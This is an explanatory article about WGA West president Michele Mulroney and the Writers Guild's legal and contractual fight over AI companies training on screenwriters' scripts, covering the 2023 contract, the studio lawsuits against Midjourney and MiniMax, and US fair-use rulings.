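# Michele Mulroney and the Writers Guild's objections to training AI on film and television scripts

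## Who Michele Mulroney is, and why screenwriters rarely own their scripts

Michele Mulroney is a screenwriter and, since September 2025, the president of the Writers Guild of America West (WGAW). The WGAW and the Writers Guild of America East (WGAE) together make up the Writers Guild of America (WGA, or the Guild), the union of US film and television writers. Since 2023 the Guild has been in dispute with the companies that build generative AI, which produces new text, images or video. These companies train their systems on very large amounts of existing material. The Guild says this material includes its members' scripts and that the companies took them without permission or payment.

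Shortly after her election, Mulroney gave her own version of the complaint in a Los Angeles Times interview, Lee's *The Writers Guild helped bring Kimmel back*. She said she was glad that some studios had sued "these AI companies that are stealing our members' work to build their models." In the same sentence, she described the lawsuits as a way for the studios to protect "their copyright." She accurately distinguished the members' work from the studios' copyright, and most of the Guild's difficulties with AI companies arise because the members don't own what they wrote.

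Few of Mulroney's own statements about AI training are on record. In 2023 the screenwriter John August, a member of the Guild's negotiating committee, presented the Guild's position to two federal agencies in his own words, though Mulroney was already a senior officer.

### Mulroney's career

Mulroney grew up in the United Kingdom, the daughter of a factory worker and a janitor, and started in theater. In her twenties she worked in development for a British film and television studio, where she read many scripts and began to think she could write one. Her first writing job was on "Wishbone," a PBS children's series about a Jack Russell terrier who imagines himself into literary classics. She now writes with her husband, Kieran, and her credits include "Sherlock Holmes: A Game of Shadows" (2011) and "Power Rangers" (2017).

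Lee reports that she served four terms on the WGAW board and six years as an officer before becoming president at 58. She won one of her earlier elections in 2019, during a fight in which the union had told its members to fire their agents. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Writers Guild Incumbents Cruise to Victory* reports that she beat an ally of the faction that wanted to reopen talks with the agencies. She and then-president Meredith Stiehm led the WGAW through the 2023 strike alongside the leaders of the WGAE, according to TheWrap's *Michele Mulroney to Become Next WGA West President After Running Unopposed*.

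Mulroney ran unopposed in 2025. She received 2,241 votes out of 2,567 valid ballots, or 87%, according to WGA West's *Writers Guild of America West Announces 2025 Officers and Board of Directors* (2025). Because she had no opponent, the result doesn't show what members think of her views on AI. She told Lee that she meant to build on the Guild's earlier gains on AI, and that writers would probably be "wrangling" it for the rest of their lives.

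### Who owns a script

The Guild's main tool is the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), the contract that sets writers' minimum pay and working conditions. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates it on behalf of the studios and streaming companies. The MBA uses the term "literary material" for what writers produce under it, such as scripts, stories and treatments.

Screenwriters seldom own the scripts they write. US copyright ordinarily belongs to the person who creates a work, but the law treats the commissioning party as the author of a work made for hire, so the writer never holds the copyright. The Hollywood Reporter, covering the entertainment unions' filings on AI in November 2023, explained that the contributions of American writers and directors typically fall under this rule. Their counterparts in the United Kingdom, France and Italy have some rights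 that they lack. A writer who produces a script on speculation, with no employer, initially owns the copyright, but a studio that buys the script will normally buy the copyright as well.

Writers have instead won protections by bargaining. The MBA gives them credit, residuals (payments when a company reuses their work) and, for some original material, "separated rights," which can include publication and stage rights. In *Speaking to the FTC about generative AI*, his remarks to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, August (2023) argued that copyright matters but is only one of the ways artists protect themselves.

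But these contractual rights are of little use against an AI company. Only the owner of a copyright can ordinarily sue for infringement. In September 2023, 17 authors, among them John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, sued OpenAI over their books. They could do so because novelists usually keep their copyrights. A screenwriter with the same complaint usually can't sue, because the studio owns the copyright. Nor can the Guild file a grievance under the MBA, which binds only the companies that have signed it. As August told the FTC, most of the real work in AI was happening at companies like Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and the Guild had no contract with any of them.

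So the Guild has had to work through others. It can press the copyright owners to act, bargain with them over how they use scripts, or ask Congress, the agencies and the courts for better rules. In a December 2024 letter, the Guild confronted the studios' chief executives and urged them to "come off the sidelines," a phrase Mulroney also used in her interview. Written By, the Guild's magazine, gives studio ownership as the reason for the letter.

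### What training does with a script

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) gives the fullest official account of training. A language model is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Developers gather text, copy it into a dataset, and convert it into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely.

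The Office's example is a passage from "Pride and Prejudice" that begins "There are few people in England." Training on it makes the model slightly more likely to predict "people" after "There are few," and does the same for each later token in the passage. The software repeats this over an enormous number of examples. The finished model writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting the next one.

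If a screenplay is in the dataset, the model is trained to predict every line of dialogue and every stage direction in turn. The developer wants a set of weights that captures general patterns of language, not a stored copy of the screenplay. AI companies rely on this point. Meta told the Copyright Office that training identifies language patterns across a broad body of content and does not aim to extract anyone's protected expression. The Guild's side can reply that training on a screenplay requires copying it, and that copyright law controls copying.

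Developers care about the quality of the text as well as its quantity, which helps explain why they would want professional writing. Google researchers reported in 2022 training a model on more than 2 billion documents. Only 4 million were books, but they made up about a fifth of the dataset by size.

### Fair use

When a copyright owner does sue, the AI company's main defense is fair use, a rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors that a court must consider:

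1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was in relation to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The U.S. Copyright Office explains that courts weigh these factors case by case rather than by formula, may consider other things too, and put the burden of proof on the party claiming fair use. Under the first factor, they mostly look at whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative," meaning it adds something new with a further purpose instead of substituting for the original.

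Writers come into this analysis only indirectly. The fourth factor concerns the market for the script or film, which belongs to the studio, even though the writer's residuals depend on it. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, tried to address the same problem for performers in its October 2023 filing with the Copyright Office. It argued that unlicensed reuse costs the owner a license fee and the performer the payment the union had bargained for, and that the analysis should count both losses.

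### What the 2023 strike won, and what it left open

The Guild went on strike on May 2, 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and stayed out for 148 days. AI training was among its demands from the start. The law firm McGuireWoods lists three demands about AI: that it could not write or rewrite literary material, that it could not serve as source material, and that material covered by the Guild's Minimum Basic Agreement "can't be used to train AI."

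Two weeks into the strike, August described the training proposal at a Copyright Office listening session. It would have barred the studios from training AI on Guild-covered scripts to produce new works derived from them, some of which might infringe copyright. August (2023) says in *AI and Copyright* that the companies rejected the whole AI proposal and would not discuss it, except to say that the technology was new and that they were not inclined to limit their future use of it. Coyle (2023) reports in *Hollywood screenwriters' deal hints at future labor battles* that the studios had wanted to leave AI until the 2026 negotiations.

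The studios conceded much of this. The Guild's agreement with the AMPTP (WGA, 2023) added Article 72 to the MBA. It starts from the premise that AI is not a person and therefore not a writer, so nothing AI produces counts as literary material. A rewrite normally pays less than an original script, but a studio that asks a writer to rewrite an AI-generated screenplay must pay the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts with no assigned material. Generating a first draft therefore saves the studio nothing on the writer's minimum. The AI draft also does not count as source material when the Guild determines credit, and it cannot disqualify the writer from separated rights.

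Under the same article, a company must tell a writer when material it supplies came from generative AI. It cannot require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write literary material, though it can require other tools, such as a plagiarism detector. Writers may use generative AI if the company consents. The companies also agreed to meet with the Guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how they use the technology. Written By later reported that the Guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that any of them was using AI to generate written material.

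The studios may have had their own reasons for conceding that AI is not a writer. The Copyright Office recognizes copyright only in work by humans, so a machine-written script might have no owner. Article 72 lets a company refuse a writer's use of AI on that ground.

The Guild won neither a ban on AI training nor payment for it. Coyle noted at the time that nothing in the deal stopped studios from training AI on scripts they own, and that the Guild had left the matter to the legal system. The disclosure rule covers only what AI produces, so it does not apply to training. In Article 72, the two sides acknowledge that the law is uncertain, and each keeps whatever rights it has. The article gives the example of a writer who holds "reserved rights" under Article 16.B, the part of the MBA on separated rights in television. That writer may still argue that training on their material falls within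 those rights and is unlawful without permission, and the Guild may argue this on the writer's behalf.

This is narrower than the Guild's own summary. WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guidance page for members, says the Guild reserves the right to assert that the MBA or other law prohibits training on "writers' material," and does not mention Article 16.B. The general reservation of rights gives that broader version some support. But the one example about training covers only writers who kept reserved rights, which a writer hired to revise somebody else's feature script would not normally have. The companies also reserved their position. Chris Keyser, co-chair of the negotiating committee, told The Hollywood Reporter just after the deal that they claimed "some ongoing copyright rights in using our material."

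The media executive Barry Diller said the writers had ended up with "a paragraph that protected nothing from no one." That seems wrong about pay and credit, but he was nearly right about training. Even the full ban would have bound only the studios. It could have stopped them from training on scripts or licensing them to others, a subject the Guild returned to in its 2026 contract, but it would not have applied to a technology company that collected scripts from the internet.

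### The Guild's case in Washington, autumn 2023

August drew that conclusion when he spoke to the FTC on October 4, a week after the strike ended. He said writers also needed public policy because the deal covered only film and television studios. He described the use of text to train language models as "theft, not fair use," and said the companies had used writers' work without authorization, attribution or compensation. AI could help creative people, he said, but only with their consent. On disclosure, he argued that consumers expect to know where a product comes from and will likely expect the same of AI output.

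August also complained that anyone could ask ChatGPT to write "in the style of" a particular writer. This is a weak copyright argument, because copyright protects particular expression, not style. But August was addressing a competition regulator, and he argued that the AI company competes unfairly by using stolen goods to undercut the seller. That argument is useful to the Guild because it does not depend on who owns the script.

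The Copyright Office was by then running its own inquiry, which covered the use of copyrighted works in training and how much developers should disclose (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023). The WGAW and WGAE filed a joint comment in October, and WGA West said more than 400 members sent their own. According to The Hollywood Reporter, the unions argued in their filings that feeding copyrighted material into AI systems is not fair use under current case law. They relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith, which concerned a magazine license for a Warhol portrait based on another artist's photograph. The Court held that changing a work is not enough to make a use transformative if the result serves much the same purpose as the original, and that a commercial purpose counts against the user.

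The Guild also joined a filing by the Directors Guild of America. In it, the two guilds objected that the work-made-for-hire rule takes power from writers and directors and gives it to producers. They proposed "moral rights," which would recognize writers and directors as the original authors and give them more say and more money when others exploit their work, even if a studio holds the copyright. Creating these rights would require an act of Congress.

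The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, told the Office that existing law was adequate and that courts should decide fair use case by case. It conceded that training a model on the James Bond films to make a competing film would probably not be fair use. The writers wanted much more from the companies that owned their scripts. "Studios should be protecting their copyrights," one Guild member told The Hollywood Reporter. The Guild sent its formal letter to the studios about a year later.

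## The demand that studios sue AI companies, and what the studios did

On November 18, 2024, the journalist Alex Reisner published an article in The Atlantic about a data set of film and television subtitles that AI companies had used for training. About three weeks later, the Guild wrote to seven studio heads and told them to sue AI companies. The first sentence of the letter cited Reisner's article.

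### What the subtitles prove

Reisner downloaded the data set after seeing it mentioned in research papers on language models, and found dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg and other companies had used it, he wrote, as quoted in beSpacific's *There’s No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*. The set includes at least 616 episodes of "The Simpsons," 170 of "Seinfeld" and every episode of "The Wire," "The Sopranos" and "Breaking Bad," according to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*. Until then, many people had suspected that AI companies trained on Hollywood's output, but nobody had confirmed it, according to Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025).

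The files come from OpenSubtitles.org, a website with more than 9 million subtitle files in over 100 languages. Its users typically extract subtitles from DVDs, Blu-ray discs or internet streams with text-recognition software, then upload them. Reisner called the files "not scripts, exactly," in a passage of his article quoted in Pixel Envy's *A Popular A.I. Training Set Includes Data from OpenSubtitles*.

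A subtitle file contains the words spoken on screen, including lines that actors improvised. It leaves out stage directions, descriptions of the action and any material cut from the script. Guild members also did not write all the words in the dataset. Nieman Lab reports that it covers documentaries by Ken Burns, Ava DuVernay and others, where much of the speech is likely to come from interviews.

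Still, a developer who copies every spoken line of an episode has copied much of its script. So Reisner's finding is strong evidence that the companies he named trained AI systems on screenwriters' words. It doesn't show that they had whole screenplays, and it can't settle whether the copying was fair use. He didn't name OpenAI or Google in that passage.

OpenAI's absence matters for a story in the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood writers say AI is ripping off their work* (2025) about John Rogers, a co-creator of the television drama "Leverage." In 2023 Rogers asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to suggest a plot for an episode. He gave it no character names, but it proposed a story about bringing down a corrupt CEO that used the show's characters. Rogers and his colleagues suspected that it had been trained on 77 episodes, five years of their work. He later learned that "Leverage" was in the OpenSubtitles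 data, along with the 2007 film "Transformers" and the series "The Librarians."

ChatGPT's answer suggests that its training text included something about "Leverage." But a model trained only on pages about the show could have produced the same plot, because the characters' names appear in reviews, episode summaries and fan pages, and a corrupt CEO is an obvious target for a crew that steals from unscrupulous rich people. Long stretches of dialogue found only in the episodes would be much better evidence, and the Los Angeles Times reports none. The subtitle data is better evidence against the companies known to have used it. Rogers also has a position in the dispute as co-chair of the WGAW's AI Advisory Committee, according to Written By.

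### The letter of December 11, 2024

The Guild addressed its letter to the chief executives of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios. TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* prints the letter in full and attributes it jointly to the WGAW's board and the WGAE's council. The letter contains nothing in Mulroney's own name.

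The Guild wrote that tech companies had "looted the studios' intellectual property" and that the studios, which held the copyrights, had "done nothing to stop this theft." It said the companies now hoped to sell the studios expensive services built on the same material.

The Guild then argued that its contract with the studios, the MBA, "expressly requires the studios to defend their copyrights on behalf of writers," citing two articles. It said that under Article 50, the studios hold "in trust" the rights reserved to certain writers of original works. Under Article 16.B, writers with separated rights keep all other rights in their material, and the Guild counted the right to train AI systems among them. A person who holds property in trust for someone else has a fiduciary duty to look after it in that other person's interest. The Guild concluded that the studios had to protect the works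 from unauthorized training and should take "immediate legal action against any company" that had used members' work.

As the Guild describes them, neither Article 16.B nor Article 50 obliges a studio to defend a copyright it owns outright for every writer who worked on the film. Article 16.B helps only writers who kept some rights in their television work, and the trust in Article 50 covers only rights that the writer kept.

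The Guild also treated it as settled that reserved rights cover training, though the 2023 contract had left that question open. Even if they do, a duty to protect something isn't necessarily a duty to sue at once. A studio could say it was meeting the duty by sending warnings or negotiating.

The Guild could have tested all this by bringing a grievance against the studios, but it doesn't appear to have done so. WGA West's list of its recent policy actions on AI, updated in November 2026, includes the letter, several court briefs and several endorsements of bills, but no grievance. The list covers policy work and a grievance can stay private, so this isn't proof. Still, there is no public sign that an arbitrator has considered the trust argument.

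### Silence from the studios

The seven studios either declined to comment or did not respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI*. Screen Daily also contacted all seven and had received no reply when it published. The Los Angeles Times asked the studios for comment again in February 2025 and got none, and the AMPTP also declined to comment.

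Meredith Stiehm, then the WGAW's president, was much blunter in that February article than the Guild had been in its letter. She said the studios had grounds to sue because they owned the copyrights, and that "frankly, they've been negligent." Tubefilter's *As Hollywood writers seek AI lawsuits* (2025) quotes the rest of her remark, that it was "a capitulation on their part to still be on the sidelines." The Guild was urging the studios to act, she said, because it hadn't got everything it wanted on training in the 2023 contract.

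The studios gave no reasons themselves. Lisa Callif, an entertainment lawyer, told the Los Angeles Times that they would have standing to sue but "have a vested interest in these AI platforms being developed." Amazon, which operates MGM Studios, had an especially direct conflict because the Guild was in effect asking it to sue Anthropic, one of the companies Reisner named, in which Amazon had invested billions of dollars. Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery had met with OpenAI, which was discussing its video generator, Sora, with studios. An OpenAI employee said the discussions had not involved licensing whole libraries. Lionsgate, which was not among the seven, had already hired the AI company Runway to build a model for storyboarding and similar work.

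A lawsuit would also be slow and expensive, and copyright rules differ from country to country. News publishers and music companies were already suing AI developers, and the media lawyer Kailin Che expected the rest of the industry to wait for those results. Waiting is a sensible way for a studio to manage its legal costs, but writers who can't sue are worse off because they have no other option.

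Meta and OpenAI replied to the newspaper. Meta said its use of information for training was "consistent with existing law." OpenAI said it used publicly available data "in a manner protected by fair use and related principles," and that this was fair to creators and necessary for American competitiveness. In these statements, neither company denied using writers' work. "Publicly available" is a generous description if it is meant to cover OpenSubtitles. Anyone can download the site's files, but its users posted them, typically after copying them from discs and streams.

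### The suits against Midjourney and MiniMax

On June 11, 2025, Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells subscriptions to an AI image generator, in federal court in California. According to their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Midjourney told Disney's lawyers on December 11, 2024, the day the Guild sent its letter, that it was reviewing a letter from them. Disney had therefore already demanded that at least one AI company stop. The Guild was wrong to say that the studios had done nothing, though it may not have known about Disney's demand. The Guild's letter can't have started Disney's dispute with Midjourney. It may have added to the pressure on Disney to sue, but there's no direct evidence of that.

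The studios' main claim is that Midjourney infringed their copyrights directly, both by copying their works to train its image generator and by producing pictures that copy their characters. In case Midjourney argues that its subscribers make the pictures, the studios also claim that it is liable for profiting from the subscribers' infringement and encouraging it.

Most of Disney and Universal's evidence against Midjourney consists of prompts and the images they produced. "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" produced Yoda. "Superhero fight scene", which names no character, produced Spider-Man. "Pixar" alone produced Sulley from "Monsters, Inc." The studios also argue that Midjourney already blocks prompts for nudity and violence, so it could block prompts for their characters.

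In September, Warner Bros., DC Comics and others sued Midjourney. On September 16, the plaintiffs from the June case sued MiniMax, a Chinese startup that had advertised its video generator, Hailuo AI, as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket." The same law firm, Jenner & Block, filed all three suits. In each, the studios allege that the company copied their works to train its system, but they focus more on what the system produces, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025).

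This emphasis makes tactical sense. In some earlier cases about text, judges had accepted that training can be fair use when the results don't resemble the originals. That argument is harder to make about a generator that produces a recognizable Darth Vader. MiniMax's slogan may also help the studios. The Supreme Court cleared Sony in 1984 over its video recorder, which had lawful uses, but in 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster had promoted its service as a way to copy films.

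This approach may require the studios to prove infringement one picture at a time, because the pictures differ from the originals and from each other. A federal law that usually protects websites from liability for what their users post might also apply, though lawyers disagree. Midjourney said in its answer that its system learns patterns and techniques as any artist does, and does not regurgitate its training material. It also said that it could not police tens of millions of users, and that some of them worked for the studios suing it.

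### Where the cases stand in late 2026

The court has combined the two Midjourney cases, and by mid-October 2026 the parties were still exchanging evidence. One dispute is over the studios' own use of AI. In June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some data about it but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. In July Midjourney asked the court for more, Moon (2026) reports in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*. According to Sizov (2026), in *Midjourney*, the order covered only AI used for images and video aimed at consumers. Midjourney argued, it reports, that if the studios were also training models on unlicensed work for internal tasks such as storyboarding, that would show that the whole industry does it.

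Writers have their own reasons to want those documents, since the 2023 contract does not stop a studio from training AI on scripts it owns. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called the request a fishing expedition. He said the studios only wanted Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows, and were not trying to stop AI or even to close the company.

Midjourney has also asked the judge to throw out the claim that it contributed to its users' infringement, citing a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited the liability of internet providers. The studios replied that the ruling does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The judge had not decided the motion by October 2026, when PayAuthors published *Magistrate judge approves a protocol*.

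PayAuthors also describes the most useful thing the studios have obtained so far, an agreement that the magistrate judge approved on September 29, 2026. Midjourney must hand over a complete copy of the images and video, with captions, that it used to train its video model and versions 4 through 8 of its image model. The copy goes into cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts. A named person must swear that Midjourney has left nothing out, and the studios can question that person under oath. Reisner had to work from a data set he could download, but a lawsuit can reach data that a company has never published. In this case, only the studios' side will see it.

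It is less clear how far the MiniMax case has progressed. None of the three suits is against OpenAI, Google or any of the six companies that Reisner named, and Disney later made a deal with OpenAI. Paramount, Sony, Netflix and Amazon also received the Guild's letter but are not among the plaintiffs. The briefs that the Guild filed in 2025 and 2026 about training on text were in cases brought by Thomson Reuters and The New York Times, not by a studio.

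### What Mulroney welcomed

Mulroney gave her Los Angeles Times interview after the studios had filed all three suits. She told Lee that the Guild was "glad to see some of the studios come off the sidelines." Three of the seven companies that received the letter had sued. She also described the defendants as companies that steal members' work to build their models, which fits these cases only loosely. Midjourney and MiniMax make pictures and video, and the training data that Midjourney must hand over consists of images, video and attached material such as captions, not screenplays.

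Writers helped create many of the characters in these cases, but in their complaint, Disney and Universal identify the characters mainly by visual features, such as Shrek's trumpet-shaped ears and the Minions' goggles. If the court rules that copying films to train an image generator is infringement, writers could use its reasoning against companies that train on dialogue. A ruling only about the images the generator produces would help writers much less, because a language model can learn from a script without reproducing a recognizable part of it.

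Writers also have no clear claim to any money the studios win. Disney and Universal ask for compensation for their losses and Midjourney's profits or, if they prefer, statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed. Any award would go to the plaintiffs, none of whom are writers, and the 2023 contract doesn't give writers any payment for training. The trust argument might help a few writers, because if a studio holds a writer's training rights in trust, money it recovers for a violation of those rights should arguably go to the writer. The Guild didn't make that claim in its letter, which asked the studios to sue but didn't mention sharing the proceeds.

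## The case against fair use, in Washington and in the courts

In March 2025, three months before Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration for help with copyright. They did so in response to its request for public comments on its AI Action Plan, a policy statement meant to keep the United States ahead in AI.

### What OpenAI and Google asked for

OpenAI said that fair use already protects training because its models use existing works "to create something wholly new and different" without eroding their commercial value, according to CJR's *The Battle over AI and Copyright Enters a New Phase* (2025). In legal terms, it was claiming that training is transformative and does not harm the market for the originals.

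OpenAI also appealed to liberty. TheWrap's *High Anxiety* quotes its request that the government secure "Americans' freedom to learn from AI" and preserve the models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material." Only the second requires an exception to copyright law, because OpenAI copies the works before its models learn from them, while a person can learn from ChatGPT without one.

The rest of OpenAI's argument was about China. The company called DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, "state-subsidized and state-controlled." It warned that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers had free access to data and American companies lost fair use. This argument doesn't fit easily into the four fair-use factors, and it assumes that American companies would go without the data rather than pay for it.

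Google also invoked competition with China, and said "fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions" were critical to America's lead. Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in large collections of material. European Union law has exceptions for it, while American companies rely on fair use. Google said such exceptions would not significantly affect rights holders and would spare developers "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations" with them.

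### Hollywood's reply

More than 400 film, television and music figures answered with an open letter to the White House. MediaPost's *Hollywood Responds To Google, OpenAI Challenges To Copyright Laws* reports that Natasha Lyonne and Bryn Mooser, who co-founded the studio Asteria Film, led the effort. Guillermo del Toro, Ava DuVernay and Paul McCartney signed the letter, as did several employees of the AI company Moonvalley. Moonvalley says it trains its video model on licensed footage, so it would benefit if its rivals had to pay too.

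According to CBS News' *Hundreds of actors and Hollywood insiders sign open letter*, the signers accused OpenAI and Google of asking the government to remove "all legal protections and existing guardrails" on copyright in AI training. That overstates what the companies wrote. OpenAI said it was relying on existing law, and Google told TheWrap that it supported "America's existing fair use framework." Neither proposed letting models reproduce protected films or scripts. The signers were closer to the truth about training itself, because under the companies' proposals, owners of publicly available work would have had no right to refuse its use or charge for it. In the version posted on Change.org, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, they complained more accurately that the companies wanted "a special government exemption."

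Neither the Guild nor Mulroney appears to have filed a comment on the Action Plan or said anything publicly about the two submissions. WGA West lists no such filing among its AI policy actions, though the list is selective. Neither Mulroney nor the Guild is among the signatories published with the letter. Many signers put "WGA" after their names, but that shows only that they were members.

The White House published the finished plan in July 2025 with no proposal on copyright and AI training. In a speech the same day, President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their systems learn from, but his remarks did not change the law.

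### The Copyright Office's report

The Copyright Office had by then concluded, in its May 2025 report, that some training would be fair use and some would not. It thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative. But it rejected the comparison with human learning, since a student's wish to learn doesn't excuse copying a whole library.

The passage most helpful to writers comes near the end, where the Office wrote that a developer goes beyond fair use when it makes commercial use of vast numbers of copyrighted works to produce expressive content that competes with them, especially if it got the works illegally.

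The administration fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, just after the report came out. In its *Statement on the Firing of Shira Perlmutter* (2025), the WGAE called the firing unlawful and demanded her reinstatement. It also welcomed the report, saying the Office had found that training through "unauthorized access" to copyrighted material exceeds fair use. The statement doesn't mention that the Office was describing only companies whose models compete with the works they copied. The report doesn't bind the courts.

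### Three rulings on training

Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a search tool for lawyers. It trained the tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to court opinions on its Westlaw service. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair-use defense. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) describes this as the first US decision on fair use in an AI case. Ross appealed, calling its use "spectacularly transformative." On September 29, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld Bibas's decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the Third Circuit's ruling as the first by an appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

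The Guild had backed the winning side in November 2025, when the WGAW and WGAE joined SAG-AFTRA and others in an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case. WGA West says the brief supported the lower court's decision that "AI training using copyrighted material without consent is not fair use." Bibas's ruling was narrower than that description. He stressed that Ross's tool did not generate new text, and Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes involve little creativity and that Ross competed directly with Westlaw. The appeals court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case," according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

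Copyright owners still see the Thomson Reuters ruling as a precedent, as the title of Madigan (2026) shows: *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Critics object that the court protected headnotes at all. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied "merger," the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. That objection doesn't threaten screenwriters, since there are countless ways to write a scene.

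Two federal judges in San Francisco issued the other two rulings, both on language models trained on books, within days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but said that training without permission would usually be unlawful. He thought a model could flood the market with competing works, but the plaintiffs had given him almost no evidence of this. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) attributes the result to "poor lawyering."

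Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright payout in US history, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’*. That came to about $3,000 a book. The settlement covered books, so it paid screenwriters nothing for their scripts. It also means no appeals court will review Alsup's reasoning.

### The four factors applied to a script

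August used the phrase "theft, not fair use" at the FTC. The word "theft" is rhetoric. In a 1985 case about bootleg Elvis Presley records, the Supreme Court held that infringing a copyright is not the same as stealing goods under the federal law on stolen property. Whether training is fair use is a legal question that no court appears to have answered for a screenplay or a subtitle file.

On the purpose of the use, the rulings on language models mostly favor the AI companies. Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative, because people read a novel for its story, while a developer uses it to build a program that can write about almost anything. Ross lost on this factor because it had built a competing research tool. A chatbot that answers questions about taxes serves a very different purpose from a screenplay. But if a company sells its model as a screenwriting tool, the scripts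 and the output serve much the same purpose, a similarity that counted against the user in the Supreme Court's Warhol decision. OpenAI and Google could reply that screenwriting is a tiny part of what their models do.

The nature of the work, one of the fair use factors, favors writers because the law protects fiction more strongly than fact. Thomson Reuters lost on this factor before Judge Bibas and still defeated Ross, so a studio suing over a drama script would start from a stronger position. A claim over the subtitles of a documentary interview would be weaker. But courts seldom decide a case on this factor.

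The amount copied seems to weigh against the developer, which takes the whole subtitle file, but courts also consider whether the purpose required so much copying and how much of the work reached the public. In 2015 the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan entire books for a search index that showed users only snippets. If a model doesn't reproduce long passages of a script, this factor probably helps the AI company.

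Most of the argument is about harm to the market. Direct substitution is hard to show, because a chatbot trained on the dialogue of "The Wire" doesn't replace the series for anyone who wants to watch it. A claim for lost license fees is more promising. If developers would otherwise pay for scripts, copying them for free deprives the owner of that payment. Alsup and Chhabria rejected this reasoning as circular, since the owner is entitled to a fee only if the use isn't fair. Bibas did consider the potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries' summary of the three cases.

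Precedent in New York, where OpenAI's case is pending, partly supports each side. The federal appeals court there held in 1994 that Texaco's copying of journal articles had cost publishers license fees, and that a court could weigh this loss against fair use. In 1998 it ruled for the producers of "Seinfeld" against the publisher of a trivia book about the show, because the book was not transformative. But it added that a copyright owner can't claim the market for transformative uses. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, cites both cases in its brief against OpenAI.

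The harm Chhabria had in mind is often called market dilution, in which a model produces so many competing works that human authors sell less. Screenwriters would have trouble proving it at present, because the contract the Guild won in 2023 left the studios that signed it little reason to start from an AI draft.

The claim that training on scripts is never fair use goes further than any of these rulings. Kadrey and the Copyright Office's report support a more limited claim, that training can fall outside fair use when the model competes with the writers whose work was copied.

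### Pirated copies and copied outputs

The source of the copies can matter as much as the training. Alsup treated the two separately, so Anthropic could win on training and still pay $1.5 billion. Others would not separate them. Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that getting material from "unsavory sources" isn't a distinct use and belongs under the fourth factor. The Copyright Alliance wants a developer's knowing use of pirated works to weigh heavily against it, and the Copyright Office thought it should count without being decisive.

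A studio could try Alsup's argument against companies that trained on the unofficial OpenSubtitles files. The argument wouldn't fit perfectly, because Anthropic could have bought the books it pirated, whereas studios don't ordinarily sell subtitle files on their own. OpenAI faces a more direct version of the claim, because the authors suing it accuse it and Microsoft of pirating their books. The Authors Guild, an organization of book authors separate from the WGA, alleges in *Unsealed Briefs in Authors' Case v. Microsoft/OpenAI* (2026) that executives at both companies knew this was illegal.

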